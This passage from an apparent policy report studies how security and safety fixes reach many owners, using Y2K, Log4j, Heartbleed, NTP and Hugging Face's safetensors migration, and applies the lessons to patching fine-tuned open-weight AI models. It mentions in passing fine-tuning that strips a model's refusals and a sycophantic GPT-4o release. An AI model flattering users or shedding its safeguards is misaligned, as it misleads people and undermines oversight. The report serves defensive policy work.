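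A supplier that said its hospital pump was ready could face a lawsuit if the pump was not. If the supplier admitted a fault, a customer could use the admission against it. Companies also worried that exchanging information with competitors would break antitrust law, which forbids them from conspiring to limit competition. In July 1998 the Department of Justice said that sharing information to solve Y2K problems did not by itself raise an antitrust issue. Congress went further that October by passing the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998).

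The Act gave companies two main protections in private lawsuits. First, if a company published a written statement labelled as a "year 2000 readiness disclosure", an opponent generally could not use it to prove that what it said was true. The pump maker could therefore admit that one model failed its tests without giving customers a statement they could use to prove the failure in court. Second, a company was not liable for a false or misleading Y2K statement unless the person suing showed, by clear and convincing evidence, that the statement was important and that the company had known it was false, meant to deceive or been reckless about the truth.

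Companies also faced less legal risk when repeating other people's Y2K statements if they named the source or said they had not checked the information. This made it easier for trade associations to collect members' test results. Federal agencies could ask companies for information in confidence, and neither the government nor anyone else could use the answers in a civil lawsuit unless they obtained the same information separately.

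The antitrust exemption covered only cooperation to prevent or correct Y2K failures, or to share information for that purpose, and it ended in July 2001. Competitors still could not fix prices, divide up customers or organise a boycott.

The Act did not protect a company from every consequence of a Y2K failure. If the pump stopped working, the hospital could still sue under its contract or warranty. Regulators could still bring cases, and investors could still sue over statements in a company's financial filings. The Act also did not protect a seller's claims in advertisements to consumers, and it did not require any disclosures.

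According to the President's Council, more companies shared information after the Act passed. Several large telephone companies said they were willing to help smaller ones, and electricity industry leaders began regional conferences where local firms compared test results. The Act plausibly encouraged this sharing, but the deadline was also getting closer, and nobody compared companies that had the protection with similar companies without it.

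AI developers and owners might be more willing to publish failed safety tests under a similar law. A company that had fine-tuned a medical model could warn others that a patch had made it worse without creating evidence against itself. The law would still need to let patients sue over any harm the model caused, as the Y2K Act let hospitals sue over a broken pump.

### Was the money well spent?

The United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K. Estimates of worldwide spending ranged from $200 billion, the international centre's figure for private organisations, to $500 billion overall. Hundreds of computer problems were reported in the new year, but there was no serious disruption. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that most had been unnecessary.

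The economist John Quiggin took the second view, arguing in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that owners should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed the others only if they failed, an approach called "fix on failure". Many small businesses did little, yet few reported trouble. Italy's official Y2K body first met only in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, but neither Italy nor Eastern Europe had serious failures.

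Quiggin also thinks the evidence was available early enough to change course. The consultancy Gartner expected 35 percent of Y2K failures to occur during 1999, as companies began using dates in 2000, and the rest, roughly twice as many, in 2000. Nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs. But many owners had already repaired their most important systems by then, so the lack of reported critical failures was weak evidence about unrepaired systems.

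Anderson had reached a similar view of small organisations in a paper dated 11 December 1999. It reports an audit of Cambridge University, whose 150 or so departments, institutes and colleges ran everything from hotels to medical laboratories. None of the bugs found would have seriously harmed the university if ignored until January. Staff could reset the date by hand on most faulty computers. If an electronic door lock failed, the university could fit an ordinary one in half an hour. Anderson concluded that the average small business owner who did nothing was probably acting rationally.

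The audit is better evidence about small owners' work than about the need for repairs in general. Suppliers had already provided patches for all the university's major equipment that needed them, including its scanners, and staff had patched the central accounting system. Cambridge needed to do little itself partly because of the suppliers' work. Anderson still feared that a large bank might fail to repair its central systems and collapse.

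The International Y2K Cooperation Center replied to critics that countries spending less tended to depend less on computers and to have started later. But its spending index already adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, so having fewer computers cannot by itself explain why the index ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. Swedish organisations may have relied more heavily on each system, and some countries' costs were easier to see than others'.

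The argument about late starters is stronger. In 1996, experts expected repairs to large business programs to cost $1 to $2 per line of code, rising to over $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Automated tools instead cut the cost to a few cents. At three cents a line, repairing a 300,000-line program would cost about $9,000 instead of at least $300,000. Late starters also knew that embedded chips needed little checking, because tests had shown that only about 0.001 percent would fail, compared with earlier forecasts of 2 to 3 percent. Italy could save money by waiting, but if every country had waited, nobody would have built the tools or done the tests.

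Quiggin is unconvinced, because if copying others was so cheap, Australia should have done it too. His criticism is fair for countries that kept spending heavily through 1999, but less so for those that started the work.

Some failures also went unreported. The Senate Special Committee noted that 32 countries, including Germany, Canada and Britain, listed no incidents on the international centre's website, even though reliable news services had reported incidents in those countries. Some owners had postponed the problem by setting their computers' clocks back. In surveys before the new year, over 70 percent of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, almost none of which the public had noticed. Quiggin sees these hidden faults as support for his case, since owners had evidently fixed them quickly and cheaply.

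The results rule out the most alarming forecasts, in which failures in unprepared places would spread through the world's power and telephone networks. They also suggest that many small owners could safely have waited. They cannot show what would have happened if large banks and benefit agencies had left their main systems alone, because hardly any did. Even Quiggin would have repaired those systems in advance. The Senate committee judged the spending necessary, but it relied mainly on what people knew in 1998 and early 1999. An agency could have learned much more by leaving a random sample of its minor systems unrepaired and counting the failures.

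Legal pressure may have made the overspending worse. Quiggin points out that a manager who repaired everything could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong, while one who chose to wait would be blamed for any failure. It was also easy for jurors to understand the bug and for lawyers to argue that the company had known about it. Broad liability might likewise lead owners of AI models to install every patch without checking whether it damaged a harmless model. A duty to test the model and respond to the result would be safer than a duty to install every patch.

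### Orders, warnings and reporting duties since Y2K

CISA first gave US civilian agencies until 24 December 2021 to deal with the Log4j vulnerability. On 17 December it issued Emergency Directive 22-02, which moved the deadline to 23 December for systems that accepted data from the internet. Agencies had to find these systems, check their software against CISA's public list, and update, protect or disconnect anything affected. They also had to look for signs that attackers had already got in. By 28 December they had to report each affected application and what they had done about it.

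If software had no update yet, an agency could meet the directive's deadline by protecting or disconnecting it. The hospital waiting for its vendor to repair the booking application would have needed the same choice. But CISA had no authority over the hospital, or over the military's and intelligence agencies' own systems.

For companies, the main pressure came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. On 4 January 2022 it warned that it would use its full legal authority against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from Log4j or similar flaws. It cited the credit agency Equifax, which agreed to pay up to $700 million after leaving a known flaw unpatched in 2017 and exposing the data of 147 million people.

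The warning reached many more owners than CISA's directive did, but it set no deadline and required no reports. A company could only guess what the FTC would consider reasonable, and the FTC would usually learn of a failure after the data had leaked. It is also unclear whether the warning led to more repairs, because most companies were already worried about attacks.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report exploited flaws in their products since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect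 themselves.

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also handle flaws throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in someone else's component will have to report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. For a flaw like the one in Log4j, this would help information and fixes reach the maintainers. But the duties apply to the vendor of the booking application, and the hospital may still not install the update.

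The Cyber Resilience Act is much better suited to flaws in the program that opens model files than to flaws in a model's behaviour. It defines software as computer code, which may not include a file of model weights distributed on its own. Its urgent reporting duty also applies only when a malicious person exploits a flaw in a system without the owner's permission. It would not apply if a model gave bad medical advice without any attacker involved, or if an owner used their own copy to get instructions for a weapon.

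### Who must act when somebody changes a model

The EU's AI Act regulates models directly, but most people who fine-tune a model do not take on the original developer's duties. The Act places those duties on the model's provider, the party that develops it and puts it on the market. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

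Few derivatives come close. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data

For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold, a third of that, is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/50,000 of the threshold. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for most models and a third of 10²⁵ for those the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

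The threshold measures the effort that goes into a modification, which is a poor guide to its danger. The fine-tuning experiments showed that a small amount of harmless training can sharply cut a model's refusals. Even a modifier who crosses the threshold has duties that mostly concern the change itself, such as documenting it and describing the new training data. The provider of a model with systemic risk has broader duties, including reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office. But these rules do not require the owner of an ordinary derivative to install the provider's fix.

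An owner has more duties if it uses the model in what the Act calls a high-risk system, such as one that assesses people's credit. If such a system does not meet the Act's requirements, its provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and tell the organisations using it. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts another system to a high-risk use, becomes its provider. A bank that built its own loan assessment system from an open-weight model could therefore have to fix biased answers even if the base model caused them.

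Those duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It also banned AI "nudification" apps from 2 December 2026. That ban covers some owners who want to keep a harmful behaviour, but authorities still have to find them.

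Many hobbyists will remain outside these rules. The Act largely exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, banned or required to carry labels telling people they are dealing with AI. Someone who posts 40 fine-tuned models for writing fiction will usually have no duty under the Act to patch them.

### What a licence can require

A developer can also use a model's licence to ask users to update. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which covered the first version of the image model Stable Diffusion, requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. It also forbids certain harmful uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass those restrictions on. The more permissive Apache 2.0 and MIT licences don't require users to update.

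An update clause is hard to enforce because the developer has to find the owner, show that it broke the licence and be willing to sue, perhaps in another country. People can also disagree about what counts as "reasonable efforts". A clinic might reasonably refuse a new base model that would wipe out its fine-tuning, but have less excuse for refusing a small adapter that passed its tests.

The clause also has to stay in the licence as people copy the model. Derivatives don't always keep their parent's licence, so some owners may never see the original terms. A developer that has already released a model under Apache 2.0 can't add a duty to those copies. It can only attach new terms to the next version or to the fix itself, and terms on the fix would give owners another reason to ignore it.

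A clearer clause could require commercial users to test their derivatives within, say, 60 days of a serious safety notice. If a derivative failed, the user would have to install the fix or stop offering the model. This would be most useful in contracts between companies that already know each other. A hospital could include the clause in its contract with a medical model's vendor and withhold payment if the vendor ignored it.

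### Replacing an immovable date

When GAO drew lessons from Y2K for other government computer projects, OMB objected that Y2K was much simpler than security because it was finite and had a fixed deadline. GAO agreed that Y2K was unusual but thought strong leadership would help with other problems too. A model developer can copy Y2K's report cards and joint tests, but it has to set the deadline itself.

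Nobody could extend the Y2K deadline, and owners who missed it risked failures in their own systems even if no regulator checked. A deadline that people set is easier to miss or move. Eleven of the 24 large US agencies missed the March 1999 target, and the EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk AI by a year or more. A flawed AI model also keeps working after the deadline and can still exchange data with other systems, so its owner may notice no difference.

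Large customers could put some of the missing pressure on vendors. Well before 2000, the US government generally told its agencies to buy only products that could handle dates from 2000 onward or that suppliers could make compliant. Hospitals could announce that from a certain date they would not buy or renew any medical model that failed the developer's test. A vendor that delayed the fix would then lose sales even if no patient had complained.

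Deadlines should run from the day a tested fix is available for the owner's kind of derivative. Two weeks was reasonable for agencies dealing with Log4j, partly because they could disconnect a system that had no update. Owners of fine-tuned models might need two months to test a patch, with a filter in place after the first few days. Regulators could ask them to report at both points and publish the results for each company, as the House subcommittee did for agencies.

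A developer could create a harder deadline by announcing a date when it will publish the prompts that expose the flaw, since anyone could try them after that. This could work for a flaw that makes a model give wrong refund advice, because the prompts would mostly embarrass the model's owner. It would be a bad idea for a flaw that helps people make weapons, because the prompts would work on every unfixed copy, including those whose owners never intended to fix them.

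## Getting intermediaries to act for many owners

Even with deadlines and licences, each owner still has to make its own repair. A company that handles thousands of copies can sometimes repair them all at once, and in two campaigns from 2014 a few such companies accounted for much of the improvement.

### One day in April 2014

Two days after the Heartbleed announcement, Durumeric and colleagues found that ten networks contained 57 percent of the vulnerable web servers but under 9 percent of all encrypted web servers. Nine of the ten belonged to hosting or cloud companies. One hosting firm, Minotavar Computers, had 18.5 percent of the vulnerable servers.

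The vulnerable share of encrypted web servers fell from 4.6 to 2.6 percent between the afternoons of 22 and 23 April, which was about half of the 4.1-percentage-point decline from 9 April to 4 June. In the first eight hours, Minotavar patched 29 percent of its systems, Euclid Systems 43 percent and ZeXoTeK 60 percent. Minotavar patched the rest of its systems over the following day.

Many of these servers returned only a default page to the scanner, probably because each hosted several websites under different names. If so, one repair by the hosting firm protected several customers without their having to install anything. In later interviews by Stivala and colleagues, hosting firms treated flaws in a customer's website as the customer's problem, but OpenSSL on a shared server is normally the host's own software.

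### What it cost to cancel the certificates

Patching OpenSSL did not help a website if someone had already stolen its private key. Browsers check that they have reached the real site using its certificate, which depends on that key. A thief with the key could impersonate the site until the certificate expired or the company that issued it revoked it. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues found in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* that most owners left their old certificates in place. Cloudflare, however, managed certificates for its customers and could replace them all.

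At first Cloudflare wasn't sure it needed to replace the certificates it managed. Cloudflare's *The Heartbleed Aftermath* describes how its staff attacked their own test server and found no trace of the private key in the memory they got back. On 11 April they put a vulnerable server online and invited the public to try to steal its key. Somebody had it within nine hours. Cloudflare concluded that a dedicated attacker could steal a key in two hours, and it replaced and revoked every certificate it managed.

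As a result, GlobalSign, Cloudflare's main certificate issuer, revoked 56,353 certificates in two days, about half of the GlobalSign certificates Durumeric and colleagues had seen in their scans. Netcraft's *Chrome users oblivious to Heartbleed revocation tsunami* (2014) gives a larger figure, almost 134,000, because it counts every new entry on GlobalSign's public revocation list.

GlobalSign's list of revoked certificates, which many browsers download to check whether a certificate is still good, grew from about 22 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes. According to Cloudflare's *The Hidden Costs of Heartbleed* (2014), the downloads added around 40 gigabits per second of internet traffic. At $10 a month for each megabit per second, that would cost GlobalSign $400,000 a month, and at Amazon's list prices more than $950,000. Cloudflare gave this as its reason for not revoking every certificate as soon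 as it heard of the flaw. It already helped distribute GlobalSign's list, so it carried most of the extra traffic without charging for it. The same traffic could have overloaded the servers of an issuer without such a partner.

The revocations also protected only people whose browsers checked for them. Chrome relied on its own shorter list, which Cloudflare's *Heartbleed Revisited* describes as limited to high-value certificates. Although Cloudflare and GlobalSign had revoked the certificates at considerable expense, many users' copies of Chrome would still have accepted a revoked one.

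### The campaign to close misused time servers

Computers set their clocks by querying servers that use the Network Time Protocol (NTP). In 2013 many of these servers also accepted a diagnostic command called monlist, which returned a list of up to 600 computers that had recently contacted them. The reply could be 4,670 times as large as the request. Attackers sent requests with a victim's address as the return address, so the servers sent the victim large volumes of replies. One such attack on a French hosting company in February 2014 reached 400 gigabits per second.

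Turning monlist off did not harm the clock service, but the owner of a time server gained little from it because the flood of traffic hit somebody else. Owners of AI models that help people harm strangers are in much the same position, so the result of this campaign is encouraging.

*Exit from Hell?* describes how Kührer, Hupperich and colleagues scanned the internet every week for exposed servers. They shared the resulting lists with contacts at hundreds of large internet providers and at national response teams, with two clearing houses that pass such data to subscribers, and with the volunteers who run a public pool of time servers. CERT/CC, the security organisation MITRE and the equipment maker Cisco published instructions for switching monlist off. The researchers had approached Cisco because about 41 percent of the time servers in a wider scan ran its software.

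The number of servers that answered monlist queries fell 92 percent, from 1.65 million on 15 December 2013 to 126,000 on 24 February 2014. By June it was 87,000.

The researchers also tracked a larger group of servers that answered a less dangerous command, called version. The same change of settings turned off both commands, but the lists included only the monlist servers. The larger group shrank by about a third, but much of that drop came from monlist servers within it. Excluding them, the group fell from about 5.7 million to 4.7 million, or 18 percent, compared with 92 percent for the monlist servers. This suggests that direct contact achieved far more than published advice. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because news coverage and attacks also concentrated on monlist, and Kührer and colleagues say they cannot prove what caused the fall.

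Network operators had their own reason to act, because the attacks could raise their costs. Czyz, Kallitsis and colleagues found in *Taming the 800 Pound Gorilla* that NTP grew from 0.001 percent of internet traffic in November 2013 to about 1 percent in February 2014. At Merit Network, which connects universities and non-profit organisations in Michigan, the attacks added about 2 percent to total traffic and raised the network's bill. Merit opened a trouble ticket for each exposed server, pressed customers to fix theirs, and limited NTP traffic in the meantime.

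Other operators seem to have blocked the requests. Kührer and colleagues found 73 networks that had more than 100 exposed servers one week and none in the weeks after. So many separate owners are unlikely to have changed their settings within days. Servers behind such a block may still have had monlist switched on, so they could be misused if the operator lifted the block.

Results depended heavily on personal contacts. In February, 2.6 percent of the originally exposed servers in the United States were still exposed, compared with 48 percent in Taiwan, and the researchers acknowledge that they knew more people in the US and Europe. They also had the impression that raising the problem with providers repeatedly helped.

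The type of equipment mattered too. The volunteers who publicised the NTP problem had been running the same kind of survey for DNS servers that attackers misused in a similar way. The number of these DNS servers had barely dropped after about a year. Czyz and colleagues suggest that many ran on equipment in customers' homes, which is much harder to update or replace than a professionally run time server.

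### Filtering attacks on Log4j

During Log4Shell, cloud and network companies could protect customers who were still waiting for an update. A company carrying web traffic for thousands of customers can add one rule that drops any request containing the text that starts a Log4j lookup. The rule takes effect in minutes, while the hospital with the booking application might wait weeks for its vendor's update.

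The vulnerable Log4j is still in the application, however, and attackers got past simple rules by splitting up the text that triggered them, which Log4j then put back together. The rule also can't stop a message that reaches the application another way, such as by email or from a computer inside the hospital. A provider that filters attacks should keep reminding customers to upgrade, because an owner who sees no attacks may assume the work is done.

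### Who could act for the owners of models

For open-weight models, at least four kinds of company or project stand between the upstream developer and the owners.

| Intermediary | What it can do | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Post warnings across a model family, add missing base-model labels, offer a corrected file, restrict downloads or remove a file | Copies that people have already downloaded or posted elsewhere |
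| Maker of compressed versions | Convert the corrected model and replace its own files | People who never download the new file |
| Program for running models locally | Warn users who open an affected file, include a corrected prompt template, choose the safer file by default | Users who don't update the program, and derivatives it cannot recognise |
| Cloud or inference service | Replace a model it runs for many customers, or filter requests and answers | Models that customers run on rented machines, unless they agree |

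An inference service runs models on its own computers and sells access to them, so it owns those copies. If 500 companies use one model through the service, it can replace the model for all of them in a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It should warn them first, because some may have built their products around the old model's answers. A cloud company that only rents out machines doesn't own the models its customers run on them, so it should not alter their weights.

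Makers of compressed versions reach unusually many users for their size, and they can act quickly because they only have to rerun their conversion on the corrected base model.

A program for running models can warn people whom a model's developer could never find. It could calculate a short code, or fingerprint, from each file's contents and check it against a list of affected files without revealing which files the user has. But like any scanner that looks for the original file, it would miss a fine-tuned derivative unless the derivative's labels included the base model's name.

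### How Hugging Face moved developers off an unsafe format

Hugging Face has run a campaign of this kind against a flaw in how people stored models. For years, most developers saved weights with pickle, Python's built-in tool for saving almost any object. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call other functions. An attacker could add instructions that deleted the user's files or stole passwords as soon as the user opened the model.

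In September 2022 Hugging Face released a replacement called safetensors. A safetensors file consists of the size of its header, then the header, which lists the name and type of each block of numbers, and then the numbers. It has no place for instructions. It also loads faster, which gave developers a reason to switch even if they didn't worry about attacks. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) quotes one developer who cared mainly about the speed.

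Hugging Face changed its defaults in stages. At first, its widely used transformers library, which loads and runs models, loaded a safetensors file whenever one was present and the user had installed the safetensors software. In March 2023 two consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week reviewing that software, according to the firm's *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023). They found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code. With that result, reported in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, Hugging Face began to install safetensors along with transformers. It planned to wait a few more months before saving new models in the format, so that most users would have software that could open them. Hugging Face's *Safetensors serialization by default* later made that change.

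A new default does not change existing files, so Hugging Face built an online tool that converted a model's weights and opened a pull request (PR) on the model's page, proposing to add the new file alongside the old one. Anyone could run the tool on any public model, so owners received requests started by strangers. One of these requests, Hugging Face's *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model*, explains that the new file is equivalent to the old one but safer and faster to load. It ends with "Feel free to ignore this PR".

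Most owners ignored the tool's requests. By August 2024 it had sent requests to 35,094 repositories, the pages that hold a model's files. According to Casey and colleagues, owners had accepted 13.9 percent and left 83.5 percent open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7 percent for requests made in 2023 to 30.6 percent for those made in 2024. Owners accepted 93 percent of requests made by Hugging Face's own staff.

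The tool still accounted for nearly all conversions of older models. Casey and colleagues examined 1,032 repositories that predated safetensors and whose owners were still updating them in 2024. They found 418 changes that added safetensors files, and 95.7 percent of these came from owners accepting the tool's requests. Of the repositories that adopted the new format, 98.7 percent also kept the old pickle file, so users with older software could still load the model.

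Hugging Face also found a way to use converted files that owners had not accepted. The demonstration on a model's page ran from the new file while the request was still open. Under a change called *Make using safetensors files automated*, if a user asked transformers for a safetensors file and the repository had none, the library looked for an open request that contained one. If it found no such request, it started the conversion tool and waited for the result. Users could choose the safer file without any action from an absent owner, and the owner's files stayed unchanged.

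The conversions sometimes failed. On Hugging Face's discussion board for the tool, users reported missing weights and a Llama 2 model whose output changed. Casey and colleagues found other owners who had received corrupted files or worse results, and one whose converted file behaved like the original model instead of the refined version. These reports don't show how common such faults were, but they explain why some owners wanted to test the file before accepting it. TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue* reported that researchers had also found a weakness in the conversion service that could have let an attacker send malicious changes to other people's models.

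*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9 percent of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle files in March 2025, two and a half years after the launch. Many of these also offered a safetensors file. Repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month, compared with over 400 million for those with only pickle.

Pickle appears to be much less common among new models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, and found that only 9.3 percent used pickle. The lower figure may simply mean that developers of new models mostly accept the default while old files remain unchanged. It does not show that owners converted four-fifths of the old files, because the two studies counted different groups of models. In April 2026 Hugging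 Face handed safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, an industry body. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) quotes an executive who calls the format a de facto standard.

Owners would probably resist a safety fix more than a file conversion, because a safety fix is meant to change the model's answers, while a conversion is supposed to leave them unchanged. If about 14 percent of owners accepted a free conversion that also made their models load faster, a hub that only offers a safety patch should expect most owners not to respond.

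### Publishing corrected files

Publishers of compressed models have also replaced faulty files. In April 2024 the maintainers of llama.cpp, a popular program for running compressed models, corrected how it split text into tokens for Meta's Llama 3. Older compressed files lacked a label that the corrected program needed. The program still opened them, but displayed a warning that answers would be worse and that the file should be regenerated. Publishers then had to convert the model again and upload the new files.

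In January 2025 Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, found mistakes in the settings and prompt template supplied with Microsoft's Phi-4, including the wrong marker for the end of an answer. Unsloth published corrected copies, some of them compressed, on its own Hugging Face page without waiting for Microsoft.

Both corrections dealt with the files around the weights and improved quality more than safety. They show that an intermediary can publish a repaired version within days. But someone who had already downloaded the faulty Phi-4 kept it until they heard about the new one. A second set of files under another name also makes it harder to tell which copy is current. The llama.cpp warning was better at reaching people who already had the old file because it appeared when they opened it.

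### When an intermediary should act without asking

An owner may reasonably object to a hub changing their model, since the hub did not fine-tune it and does not know what it is for. One compromise is an opt-out period, in which the hub announces a change and makes it after, say, 30 days unless the owner refuses. Owners closed only about 2.6 percent of the safetensors requests without accepting them. If Hugging Face had treated silence as agreement, the new file would have gone into about 97 percent of the repositories instead of 14 percent.

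An owner's silence is weak evidence of agreement, though, especially if they abandoned the account years ago. It is enough to justify adding a file that doesn't change the model's answers. If a patch does change them, the hub could keep the original available but offer new users the patched version first, so anyone who wanted the old version would have to choose it.

Changing a default can also break things. For years, PyTorch, the main software for building models, had offered a safer method of loading pickle files that permits only a short list of functions. According to PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, its developers warned users from version 2.4 that this method would become the default, and made the switch in version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues tested 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle files, and 15.4 percent contained at least one model that the safer method could not load.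 Flair, a library for analysing text, turned the protection off to keep its models working, so its users got no benefit from the new default. A hub or library that plans such a change should first test it on popular derivatives and help their owners adapt.

Removal is harder to justify when the hub relies on an automatic scanner. Hugging Face checks pickle files with PickleScan, which Qin and colleagues found wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, or 25.1 percent. The sample was not typical, since the hub had no scan result for 685 of the files and had labelled the other 21 unsafe. But all 21 were harmless, so deleting them automatically would have removed 21 working models and stopped no attack. A mistaken warning label does less damage than a mistaken removal, so hubs should remove a file only after a person has checked it, and they should give the owner a way to appeal.

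When a hub removes a model, some owners will move it to another site. Removal may still be worthwhile for a model built to help people cause harm, because it deters casual users. But it could easily make matters worse for a customer-service model with a fixable flaw, since the new site may not show the warning or the name of the base model. A hub that takes down the weights can leave the page up with an explanation and the model's lineage, so that people who already downloaded the model can still find out what was wrong with it.

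The most serious objection is that a service able to repair thousands of models could also damage them. The weakness in the safetensors conversion service could have let an attacker do this. Signed updates reduce the danger. The upstream developer signs the fix with a secret key, and each owner's software checks the signature with the matching public key before installing anything. An attacker who took over the hub could not forge the signature without also stealing the developer's key.

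A signature proves who made a file and that nobody has altered it since, but the file may still be a bad update. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, for example, did come from OpenAI. A hub can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages. If a patch would break 2 percent of 20,000 derivatives, sending it to all of them at once would break 400. Sending it to 500 first would break about ten, and the hub could stop there while the developer investigated.

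Owners also need to be able to go back to the previous version, so the hub has a strong reason to keep the old files. Keeping them would also let someone deliberately undo a safety fix. For most flaws that is an acceptable risk, because people who want the old behaviour can usually find a copy elsewhere. If the old version could help someone make a weapon, the hub should restrict it and let the owner apply for access while the developer repairs the patch.

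## Checking what was fixed and what remains

A developer who has sent a patch to a few hundred derivatives needs to know whether it worked before sending it to thousands more. Later, the developer has to decide whether enough owners have installed it to end the campaign. Both decisions depend on the fix rate, which is the share repaired by a given date. That share can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by affected copies, owners or use.

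Suppose 101 owners run 1,000 flawed copies of a medical model. A hosting company runs 900 of them, and 100 clinics run one each. The largest clinic's copy answers 60 percent of all patients' questions, and the hosting company's copies answer 30 percent.

| Who installs the fix | Copies fixed | Owners fixed | Use fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hosting company | 90% | 1% | 30% |
| Only the largest clinic | 0.1% | 1% | 60% |
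| Every clinic, but not the hosting company | 10% | 99% | 70% |

The same thing happened with Log4Shell. Tenable (2022), which sells security scanners, found the flaw in about 10 percent of the computers, applications and devices it examined in December 2021, and in 2.5 percent by October 2022. If the total stayed about the same, owners had repaired about three-quarters of the affected systems. But Tenable's headline was that 72 percent of organisations remained vulnerable, which counted every organisation that had not repaired everything. A large organisation has many chances to miss something. With 100 affected machines and a 98 percent chance of fixing each, it would have only about a 13 percent chance of fixing them all.

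The 72 percent is hard to interpret for another reason. In the same announcement, Tenable says that 53 percent of organisations were vulnerable during the study. The share still vulnerable at the end can't be higher than that unless the two figures cover different groups, and Tenable doesn't explain which groups it used.

Repaired systems can also become vulnerable again. Of the systems that were vulnerable in October 2022, 29 percent had the flaw again after a full repair. For instance, an organisation that sets up a new server from an old disk image also reinstalls the old Log4j. Somebody therefore has to keep measuring the fix rate after it first looks good.

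The results also depend on which machines are counted as affected. Foojay's *Java4Shell* (2026) describes a flaw, made public on 17 November 2026, in the software that runs Java programs. To find out whether an attacker could use it, an owner has to establish which version of Java is present, whether that version includes the faulty code, whether the computer's processor uses that code, and whether an outsider's data can reach it. Scanners usually establish only the first one or two, so a count based on them will include machines that nobody could attack. A count of Log4j versions has the same problem, because it includes owners who kept an old version but deleted the dangerous file.

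### Heartbleed's curve

A harmless test for Heartbleed let outsiders count vulnerable servers without relying on owners' reports. Durumeric and colleagues used it in repeated scans of the million most popular websites and random samples of 1 percent of the public internet.

Their scanner had a bug. It marked every server as safe until a test showed otherwise, so servers that took too long to respond stayed marked as safe. The team estimated the error by comparing scans from 24 April and 1 May. About 6.5 percent of servers appeared safe in the first scan but vulnerable in the second. Owners rarely undo a patch, so the April results for these servers were almost certainly wrong.

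After testing each server, the May scan also tried to fetch its home page, which would arrive only if the test had finished. No page arrived from 24 percent of servers, and 44 percent of those appeared safe, so at most about 10.5 percent of the May results (0.24 × 0.44) could be wrong. The team concluded that the scanner missed between 6.5 and 10.5 percent of vulnerable servers.

An error of this size hardly changes the overall share of vulnerable sites. If a scan found 3.1 percent, the true figure would be between 3.3 and 3.5 percent. But the error would make a comparison of individual servers unreliable. Between April and May, owners patched only 0.36 percent of the vulnerable servers that kept the same certificate and gave a reliable result in May. Anyone comparing the two scans server by server could have counted 20 or 30 false repairs for each real one. In their notification trial, Durumeric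 and colleagues avoided this by counting a server as fixed only when repeated scans agreed.

The most popular sites were fixed fastest, and all of the top 500 were safe within 48 hours. The table shows what happened across a wider group of sites after the team's first scan, two days after the announcement.

| Group | Vulnerable on 9 April | Vulnerable on 4 June | Fall since 9 April |
|---|---|---|---|
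| Encrypted sites among the million most popular | 11.5% | 3.1% | 73% |
| All public encrypted web servers | 6.0% | 1.9% | 68% |

Among the popular sites, repairs slowed sharply after about two weeks, and the vulnerable share fell only slightly between 26 April and 4 June.

These fix rates depend heavily on the starting date. If the count starts from the team's estimate that 24 to 55 percent of the popular sites were vulnerable before any patching, owners had fixed between 87 and 94 percent of them by June, instead of 73 percent. The remainder, meaning the copies still unfixed once the fix rate levels off, is about 3 percent of sites either way. A developer who reports a fix rate should also give the starting date and the size of the remainder.

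Another series of scans shows the same levelling off. Graham (2014), in *300k vulnerable to Heartbleed two months later*, counted about 600,000 vulnerable systems when the flaw became public, about 300,000 a month later and 309,197 a month after that. Graham concluded that people had stopped even trying to patch. The total would also have stayed level if new vulnerable machines had come online as fast as others were repaired, so it is weaker evidence about individual owners. Graham's counts also can't be combined into one curve with those of Durumeric and colleagues, who estimated that 2 million web servers were vulnerable two days after the announcement, more than three times Graham's first figure.

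### Repairs that stopped halfway

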